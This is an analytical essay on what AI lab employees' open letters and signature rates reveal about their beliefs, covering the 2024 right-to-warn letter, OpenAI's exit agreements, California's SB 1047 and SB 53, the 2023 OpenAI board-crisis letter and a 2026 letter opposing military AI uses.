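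An anonymous survey of lab staff could show whether those who didn't sign disagreed with the texts or were unwilling to support them publicly. It would have to verify that respondents worked at the labs, and ask whether they support each text and whether they would sign it under their own names. If 40% supported a prohibition but only 1% would sign publicly, the silence would be mostly due to fear or reluctance. If only 2% supported it, most staff would be silent because they didn't support it. The survey could also show half of the respondents the pause letter as published and the other half a version with the same demands but no criticism of the labs. If many more of the second group were willing to sign, the criticism would be deterring people. If the numbers were the same, the demands would be the more likely obstacle.

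Former employees can sign without fear of offending a manager, so their signatures offer an easier but less reliable test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, signed the 2025 statement and called it basically common sense. But people often leave a lab because they object to what it is doing, so a high signature rate among former employees would not show what the people who stayed believe. Better evidence would come from people who refused to sign while employed, left for an unrelated reason such as a family move, and then signed the same text.

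## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

People who left OpenAI in early 2024 could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024, was partly a response to that threat. Thirteen current and former lab employees signed it, six of them anonymously.

The signers described risks including deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could end in human extinction. They hoped that guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public could reduce these risks. But they argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and could not all be relied on to share what they knew about their systems. Until governments supervised the labs effectively, employees would be among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality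 agreements stopped employees from speaking. Whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish critics by hindering benefits they had already earned.
- Current and former employees would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
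- Staff could also raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

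### The thirteen signers

| Lab | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

The former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, also signed by name. Nanda was the only current employee of any lab to do so. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers* (Verma and Tiku, Washington Post) also mentioned Anthropic, probably because Nanda had once worked there. Nobody who was at Anthropic or Meta at the time signed. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter in a separate list.

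Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current ones did. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told the New York Times that the current OpenAI employees feared retaliation, according to the NZ Herald's version of the report. The letter does not explain how anyone checked that the anonymous signers had worked at OpenAI, so readers have to trust the named signers on this.

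Nanda's signature is good evidence of his opinion, because he took a risk that no current OpenAI employee took. He may have risked less than they would have by doing the same, since the previous month's scandal concerned OpenAI and his own employer was not the letter's obvious target.

### What leaving OpenAI could cost

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that employees earn over time. Employees would normally expect to keep vested units after leaving. But in a separation letter, OpenAI told departing staff that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units.

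That release contained a non-disparagement clause that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed these terms on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024).

In two cases that Piper reviewed, departing staff had only seven days to sign before the papers expired, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. After one man declined to sign and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and said instead that he might be unable to sell it. Piper found that most former employees gave in.

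VentureBeat reported that Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that he resigned in April 2024 because it had not. He refused to sign the exit papers before Vox had exposed them, when he had every reason to think he would lose all his vested equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. Because he was prepared to lose that money, his refusal is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature on the letter two months later.

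Other people noticed the threat less. Several former employees disclosed their terms in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One had left before any equity vested. Another had signed the release but assumed that OpenAI did not really intend to sue people for fair criticism, and probably never considered that it might take the equity back.

On 18 May Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He added that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. According to Business Insider, Vox published company documents four days later that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, including one from April 2023 that he had signed.

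On 23 May, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to NBC Los Angeles. A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the people released as a majority of past employees, so an unknown minority may still have been unable to sign a critical letter.

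The right-to-warn letter appeared twelve days after this retreat. By then, its seven former OpenAI signers risked much less than they would have a month earlier. However, they were relying on a promise from the company they were criticising, and keeping their equity units did not guarantee that they could sell them. The four current employees also risked their jobs, future equity and standing with their managers.

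### Four signatures in a company of 1,000

OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people in May 2024, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by a former employee who joined that month. By September it had more than 1,700, according to a New York Times article that The Star also ran, as *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024). The four current employees who signed the letter were therefore about 0.4% of the May headcount and 0.2% of the September headcount.

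If only concerned employees signed, and half of them did, eight people at OpenAI were concerned. If one in a hundred signed, 400 were concerned, or about 40% of the staff. Careful organisers could easily have produced even a rate that low. If 400 employees were concerned, for example, the organisers might have approached only the eight they trusted most, and four of those might have agreed. The organisers had good reason to ask few people, since anyone they asked might have told a manager. They could hardly have canvassed colleagues at work either, because nearly all communication at OpenAI ran through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

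The signing rate is much higher if only safety staff are counted as eligible. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of the work humans do. About 16 were left by August 2024. If all four current employees who signed belonged to this group, between 13% and 25% of it signed. But they signed anonymously, so they could equally have worked on something else.

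Some evidence suggests that concern was far from universal. The technology newsletter Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that most OpenAI employees seemed content, and that the vast majority had threatened to quit in 2023 unless Altman returned as chief executive. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes many people working on safety, but more of them on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons than on AI that seeks power.

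*Reflections on OpenAI* also suggests that longer-serving staff were more likely to see the company as a research lab or a non-profit. About 80% of the staff in September 2024 had joined after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Saunders joined in about 2021 and Kokotajlo in 2022, so the people they knew best probably included a higher proportion of worried employees than the company as a whole.

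Kokotajlo did not think that the rest of the staff secretly agreed with him. He told Goldman that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company, so it was unsurprising that labs conclude that winning the race to AGI themselves would be good for humanity. If he was right, many of those who did not sign had no hidden fears, and an anonymous survey would correctly record them as unconcerned, but their disagreement with him did not rest on independent reasons.

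At least one person who was clearly concerned about safety did not sign the letter. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May and complained publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Sutskever did not sign either.

### A right to speak and a 70% estimate

Signatories endorsed the view that AI poses serious risks, possibly including extinction, and that staff should be free to discuss them. The letter gives no probabilities or dates for these risks and does not propose a pause in AI development. An employee who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could one who mainly objected to the exit agreement she expected to face.

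A worried employee might want anonymous reporting and an end to non-disparagement agreements, but think that nobody should publish a company's confidential information on their own judgement. That employee could not honestly endorse all four of the letter's principles. The 2023 extinction statement had no comparable obstacle, so not signing the right-to-warn letter is weaker evidence that someone was unconcerned about extinction than not signing the statement.

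Kokotajlo's own views went much further than the letter. He told the New York Times that he saw a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027. The newspaper attributed both estimates to him alone, but they were the only ones in an article about a group of "insiders", so a reader could easily mistake the 70% for the group's opinion. The letter doesn't show that any other signer shared his estimate, and "catastrophically harm" covers outcomes well short of extinction.

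The same report said Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed that the version contained GPT-4, but Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in those tests. Platformer thought this was little evidence from a group alleging recklessness, and complained that the signers said little about what safe development would look like. It acknowledged that confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more. The lack of detail therefore shows little about how worried the signers were.

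### The companies' replies and Saunders's testimony

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial, and had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The signers had also asked for access to regulators and an independent organisation, which an internal hotline doesn't provide. It also does little for employees who don't trust the company to protect their identity. Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to Verma and Tiku.

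On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee and attached the letter to his *Written Testimony* (2024). He had worked at OpenAI for three years and thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. Such a system might carry out cyberattacks on its own or help create new biological weapons, and he feared that OpenAI would miss dangerous capabilities because it had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing.

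Saunders also alleged to the senators that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He asked for legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers, and for outside testing of models before and after release.

His testimony shows far more about what he believed than his signature does. In his own statement he spoke of catastrophic harm but gave no probability and did not mention extinction. He may have chosen his words for the senators, but the omissions are a reason not to assume that he shared Kokotajlo's 70%. He also said that he "and other employees who resigned" doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, a claim that does not cover the employees who stayed.

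### Former staff and the 2025 restructuring

In 2025 former OpenAI employees continued to criticise the company by name, this time over a planned restructuring that would end a non-profit's control of it. Fortune (2025) reported that on 11 April twelve former employees sought to file an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had advised the right-to-warn group without charge, filed the motion for them.

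Less than two weeks later, nine former employees were among more than 30 people who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the restructuring. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that five of the nine had also joined the brief, so the two documents had 16 former employees between them, not the 21 that adding the lists would give. Hilton and Kokotajlo had also signed the right-to-warn letter, so adding up the signatures on each document would count them more than once.

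These signatures are evidence of distrust of OpenAI's leadership, and much weaker evidence of fear of extinction. The people who wrote to the attorneys general argued that ending the non-profit's control would breach a duty to the public. Someone could agree while thinking extinction very unlikely.

Some former employees' new jobs may also have influenced what they said. Todor Markov, who supported the court brief, had moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. In a declaration to the court, he accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. A competitor's employee has less to fear from OpenAI and may benefit if it loses, although Markov could have formed his opinion before he moved. OpenAI also pointed out that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic, but the organisers of the letter to the attorneys general replied that none of its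 signers did.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers some reports that older whistleblower laws left out. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office traced the bill to recommendations from a group of experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to an analysis by the California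 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

Most lab staff are not covered employees under SB 53. A recruiter does not qualify, and neither does an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed. California's older law still protects other employees who report violations of the law to the authorities. It may now be more useful to them, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework, so an ordinary engineer who reported this would be reporting a violation.

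SB 53 does little to protect employees who sign open letters. It does not cover disclosures to the public, which the right-to-warn signers wanted protected when other processes had failed, and a general warning about AI would rarely identify a specific danger anyway. The law may even lead fewer employees to sign, since those worried about a particular model can now go to the attorney general instead.

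From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that covered employees make. A report about one dangerous model will not show whether the employee who made it expects human extinction. But employees will be able to report without their colleagues seeing their names, which all four OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter chose to withhold.

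## The employees' letter for California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could enable attacks on public infrastructure, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). They would also have needed a written safety plan and a "full shutdown" capability, according to Fortune (2024). The final version required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The state could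 have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and employees who reported dangers to the attorney general would have been protected.

Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that none of the major AI companies supported the bill in mid-August 2024. Google and Meta opposed it publicly. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter that the federal government should regulate. Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was changed substantially. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, instead of rules that the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, and Dario Amodei then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, supported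 the bill, and so did the company, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### Two former employees answer OpenAI

On 22 August, two signers of the right-to-warn letter wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. Their complaints included a major security breach, the early release of GPT-4 in India and the exit agreements that had threatened their equity.

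Saunders and Kokotajlo also used the letter to answer OpenAI's arguments against the bill. They wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The main difference was that California could enforce the bill. They saw no prospect of meaningful regulation from Congress, and if Congress did act, its law could override California's. They also dismissed warnings that AI developers would leave the state, because the bill covered anyone who did business there and because OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act but had not left.

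OpenAI replied that the two men had misrepresented its position, according to *Disappointed but not surprised*. The company pointed to bills in Congress that it had endorsed and repeated that rules for frontier models belong at the federal level. Those endorsements are consistent with wanting regulation, but also with wanting to delay it, if OpenAI expected the bills to fail.

Saunders and Kokotajlo chose the words of their letter themselves, so it is unusually good evidence of what they believed. They warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons and quoted Sam Altman's remark that the worst case for AI could be "lights out for all of us", but Kokotajlo left out his 70% estimate. If he described the danger in such moderate terms when lobbying politicians, other people who signed moderate letters may also have feared worse than their letters described.

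### The letter of 9 September

By September both houses had passed the bill, and Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. On 9 September current and former employees of several frontier labs published a letter supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quoted its two main claims. The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also wrote that frontier labs can feasibly test whether their models could cause severe harm, and should put reasonable safeguards in place. They thought SB 1047 "represents a meaningful step forward", according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

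Signers did not need to believe that AI might cause human extinction. A security engineer who worried only about hackers could agree with the whole letter. In other ways the letter was stronger than the 2023 extinction statement. It described the danger as near and supported a specific law that would bind the signers' own employers, while the 2023 statement gave no date and included no request to anyone in particular.

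Axios and Tech.co did not name the organisers. Tech.co reported 113 signers and Axios around 120. After the veto, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among their supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). That description did not mention that some signers were former employees, including Geoffrey Hinton, Kokotajlo and Saunders.

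According to a San Francisco Standard count repeated by Tech.co, 37 of the signers worked at companies that opposed the bill. The other 76 included staff of labs that supported it, former employees and anonymous signers, but Tech.co did not say how many were in each group. Some of the anonymous signers may also have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so at least 37 signers contradicted their employer.

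| Lab | Company's position | Current staff known to have signed | Approximate headcount | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google opposed | 19 | 2,600 (May 2024) | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | opposed | 15 | 1,700 (September 2024) | 0.9% |
| Meta | opposed | 3 | 1,200 in AI research (2024, a rough guess) | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | favourable after amendments | not reported | 500 (May 2024) | below 15% |
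| xAI | supported | at least 1 | not reported | unknown |

The upper limit for Anthropic assumes that all of the other 76 signers worked there, but at least four did not: Hinton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. The true rate was therefore lower, though it could still have been several times OpenAI's. The eligible pool is especially uncertain for Meta. If anyone at the company could sign, the denominator is its whole workforce of tens of thousands, and the rate is close to zero.

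As with the earlier letters, these rates do not show how many staff agreed. Assuming only supporters of the bill signed, OpenAI would have had 30 supporters (2% of its staff) if half of them signed, or 750 (44%) if one in fifty did.

Comparing the letter with earlier ones is more informative. The extinction statement also had fifteen signatures from OpenAI employees by the day after its launch in May 2023, when the company was much smaller and its chief executive had signed too. At Google DeepMind, the equivalent number fell from 33 to 19. Staff may have become less worried over those sixteen months, but the later letter was also riskier to sign and required agreement with a particular bill, either of which would lower the count too.

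Four current OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter in June 2024, all anonymously. In September, 15 current employees signed the letter supporting SB 1047, apparently under their own names, although the company had publicly opposed the bill. OpenAI's staff grew over the summer, but not nearly enough to explain the increase. The later letter was probably easier to sign because it supported a law instead of accusing the labs of silencing their critics, and because it had more than 100 signers. OpenAI had also dropped its worst exit terms shortly before the June letter, and by September employees had had more time to see whether it stuck to that decision. The increase therefore doesn't show that concern at OpenAI had grown.

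### Signing against an employer

OpenAI employees who signed were publicly contradicting their company, which opposed the bill. Few people would do that just because a friend asked. At Anthropic, the chief executive had cautiously approved of the amended bill and co-founder Chris Olah signed the letter, so an employee with no strong opinion had little reason to refuse.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that two labs each have 1,000 employees, of whom 200 support the bill. The first lab opposes the bill, and 5% of the supporters and 0.1% of the other employees sign, giving 10 signatures from supporters and about one from someone else. The second lab favours the bill, and 30% of the supporters and 3% of the others sign, giving 60 signatures from supporters and 24 from the rest. The second lab produces nearly eight times as many signatures, but the probability that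 a randomly chosen signer supports the bill is about 71% there, compared with 93% at the first lab.

The contrast between the real companies is less sharp. Amodei had expressed doubts about parts of the bill, so an Anthropic employee who supported it without reservation went a little further than the company. Some lab staff had also wanted a stronger bill than Anthropic did. A researcher at a top company, which Lovely did not name, wrote to him that safety colleagues "seem broadly supportive" of SB 1047 and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter", meaning the company's request for changes. If any of these colleagues worked at Anthropic and signed the employees' letter, their signatures would be better evidence of their views than signatures given out of loyalty to the company.

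The researcher's message is also the only direct evidence here about people who may not have signed. It is one person's impression of colleagues working on safety, the group most likely to favour the bill. Still, it suggests that more people supported SB 1047 than were prepared to tell the governor so.

Opposing the company may have been less risky at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, because the opposition to the bill came from Google, a much larger parent company, and a researcher's own manager may not have cared about the bill. Keele took no obvious risk at xAI, because Musk supported it. But as head of legal, he would probably have had to help the company comply, so his signature is some evidence that he thought the bill workable.

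Former employees risked the least by speaking out. Scott Aaronson had just finished two years at OpenAI when he publicly disagreed with it. His *In Support of SB 1047* explains that OpenAI had never offered him equity or asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, so it had no power over him as long as he kept its secrets. Because he could oppose the company at almost no risk, his reasons are better evidence of his beliefs than the fact that he spoke.

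### Fear of AI and support for the bill

An employee could be very worried about AI and still want Newsom to veto SB 1047. The simplest reason was the one OpenAI gave, that a federal law would be better. Aaronson thought this a poor excuse. He believed that Congress had essentially no chance of acting soon, and that anyone serious about a problem should accept a useful step now instead of waiting for an ideal one. Wiener also preferred a federal law but did not expect one. Still, an OpenAI employee who sincerely agreed with the company would not have signed, however dangerous they thought its models were.

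Other objections concerned the bill's design. Nick Moran, commenting on Aaronson's post, accepted that developers should test whether their models could, for example, take down a power grid. But the bill also made developers responsible for many versions that other people might create by modifying a model or combining it with other software. Moran did not see how anyone could test all of these versions, and feared that companies would have to stop releasing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aaronson replied that removing this requirement would gut the bill, because anyone with a model's weights can easily strip its safeguards. Moran agreed with the letter's second claim, at least in general terms, but still could not honestly have signed the letter.

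A commenter called Neil worried that the bill might make AI less safe. If courts judged a company's conduct partly by its safety plan, its best defence after an accident would be that it had done the same as everyone else. Companies would therefore copy each other's plans, and could all overlook the same danger. This objection would appeal most to someone who thought a catastrophe was possible. Opponents described their open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, as a call for higher standards in AI safety law.

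People with little fear of AI could also support the bill. Aaronson argued in the comments that anyone who finds it ridiculous that current AI could cause serious harm should not mind a liability rule, since the rule has significant consequences only if such harm occurs. His argument leaves out the cost of tests and audits. Another commenter, Charlie, expected that attempts to make it a good law would mostly fail, but wanted it passed anyway because later laws could build on it.

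Whistleblower protection was another reason to sign, and it mattered particularly to lab staff. An analysis by the California State Assembly quoted the right-to-warn letter and presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen the labs' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* includes one supporter's view that the reporting channels the bill would create were even more useful than protection from retaliation, since employees often do not know whom to tell or what they may disclose. An employee who had been afraid to report a problem at work might sign for this reason alone, without any firm opinion about biological weapons.

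The employees most worried about AI may have had the least reason to sign. Aaronson pointed out that the bill might seem basically irrelevant to someone who expects an AI to improve itself rapidly and take over. He thought such a law would help most if the dangers of AI grew gradually, giving governments time to respond. Support for SB 1047 may therefore have been highest among moderately worried people. The employees who didn't sign would then include some of the most worried as well as those who were not worried at all.

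Support for the bill in opinion polls depended on how the pollsters described it. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% when supporters and opponents agreed on a neutral wording, and that support was strong among tech workers. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill as creating a new state agency that could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars, found 28% in favour and 46% against. There is no poll of the employees who were asked to sign the letter, and these results can't replace one, because "tech workers" covers far more people than the staff of frontier labs.

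### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also thought the bill too broad, according to Fortune (2024), and proposed a group of researchers to develop new safeguards. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and AI start-up founder who had opposed the bill, was to lead it.

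Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really opposed the bill for neglecting small models, and suspected that Newsom was returning favours to wealthy donors. The blog's account came from anonymous supporters of the bill, and it admitted that it did not fully understand why the donor it thought most important opposed the bill.

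Wiener welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them. The veto is not evidence that Newsom rejected the employees' view of the danger, whatever his motives were. His stated position was much like that of an employee who took the risks seriously but declined to sign the letter because of how the bill was written.

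## Staff letters on other subjects: OpenAI's board crisis and military use

Far more lab employees have signed letters on other subjects than the roughly 120 who supported SB 1047. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI demanded that its board resign, and in early 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse certain military uses of AI. Neither letter was about extinction, so they help show how much the number of signatures depends on things other than fear of AI.

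### 747 of 770 employees

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Monday, employees wrote to the directors that the board was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wanted the whole board to resign and two new lead independent directors to take over. According to the Jersey Evening Post, the signers wrote only that they "may" otherwise leave and join Altman at Microsoft, which had just announced that it was hiring him.

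Around 500 employees signed the letter at the outset, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The last count, at the end of the day, was 747 out of 770, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other reports give 745, which is also about 97%. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that it could not confirm that all the signers were employees, but a few false names would hardly change the percentage.

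It is unusually clear who could have signed this letter, because only one company's staff were eligible, and nearly all of them must have heard of it. How to interpret the signing rate still depends on what the signers stood to gain and how free they felt to refuse.

### Shares, jobs and a bluff

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had offered to lead a purchase that valued the company at $86 billion, but it had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported only that his absence could jeopardise it. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, told the podcast network TWiT that the employees "were looking at millions of dollars each". Equity therefore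 gave employees a reason to sign this letter, whereas it gave them a reason to keep quiet in the case of the right-to-warn letter.

The signatories also had other job options. The letter said Microsoft had promised positions for all OpenAI employees, as Gulf News reported, and Fortune (2023) added that the software company Salesforce had offered to match their pay. However, few of them wanted to take the Microsoft offer. One told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Altman returned two days after the letter, so nobody had to carry out the threat, and the signatures do not show how many people would have resigned.

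Employees had motives besides money. On the podcast *Artificial* (2024), Hagey also said that they found Altman inspiring and enjoyed building what they thought was one of the most important products in the history of technology. Employees could have signed readily because they admired Altman or because they mainly wanted to sell their shares.

### How a high rate produces pressure

Some employees felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of Business Insider's reporting. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. She had an interest in this explanation, since the alternative was that the staff thought she was wrong.

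This kind of pressure grows as more people sign. Nobody notices which colleagues are missing from a statement signed by 29 people at a company, but when 747 of 770 employees sign, anyone can work out who the other 23 are, and those 23 would be working for Altman if he came back. Each signature also gave the next person a financial reason to sign, because shares in a company that everyone else had left would be worth very little.

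In the earlier formula, this means that b, the share of unconvinced people who sign anyway, may be far above zero. Suppose 80% of the unconvinced staff signed, along with everyone who was convinced that the board should go. A 97% signing rate would then mean that 85% of the staff were convinced. If 94% of the unconvinced staff signed, the same rate would mean that only half were convinced.

Two of the best-known signers had mixed views of Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, says that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave the board evidence of Altman's conduct before it dismissed him. Sutskever also voted for the dismissal. Both then signed the letter against it. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote on X that everyone at OpenAI was "united". Nearly all of them did want Altman back that week,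 but they did not all trust him.

The letter is even weaker evidence of staff views on AI risk. Altman, Sutskever and Murati had signed the extinction statement six months earlier. An employee who feared extinction might have preferred OpenAI under Altman to the same researchers inside Microsoft, which had no comparable charter. After a later review, a law firm concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, objected that OpenAI had not shown the firm's report to employees or the public. When the staff signed the letter, they had not heard the board's real reasons, whatever those were.

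### The employees who did not sign

Little is known about most of the 23 people missing from the list. Some may have been ill or on leave. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused to sign "despite pressure". He named "Andrej and Jan" as the most senior of the others who did not sign, presumably meaning Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who led Aschenbrenner's team.

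Aschenbrenner agreed with the signers' main demand. By Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign, because it had lost the employees' trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. It did ask for two independent directors, so he may have wanted a stronger guarantee. His missing signature did not mean that he supported the board, and Murati's signature probably did not mean that she had confidence in Altman.

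Two of these three non-signers worked on safety, so safety staff may have been more likely to refuse. But three people are too few to establish this, and Sutskever, who led the same team as Leike, signed.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner the following spring. He told Patel that before firing him, a company lawyer asked whether he was loyal and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking, while he believes a major reason was a memo he had sent to the board about poor security. His account suggests that the company was still interested in who had supported Altman several months after the crisis, but it does not show that he was fired for refusing to sign.

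### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on military use of its models. Dario Amodei refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic also risked losing a $200 million contract, according to The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*.

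Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was asking their companies for what Anthropic had refused, and was using each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they added. The list of names countered this by making the signers' position common knowledge. They asked their leaders to keep refusing permission for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight".

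Signers did not have to oppose all military work, or even autonomous weapons in principle. Fanpage.it's *L’IA non deve uccidere* reported that Anthropic objected to such weapons partly because current AI is not reliable enough. An engineer who would accept them once they worked well could sign the same letter as a pacifist.

The number of signers more than quadrupled in under two weeks. Axios (2026) and Lee (2026) reported the first two counts in the table, and Fanpage.it reported the third. The others come from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* and Fortune (2026).

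| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 26 February | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 |
| Friday 27 February | 176 | 47 | 223 |
| 27 or 28 February | 350 | 65 | 415 |
| Saturday 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| Monday, probably 2 March | 691 | 96 | 787 |
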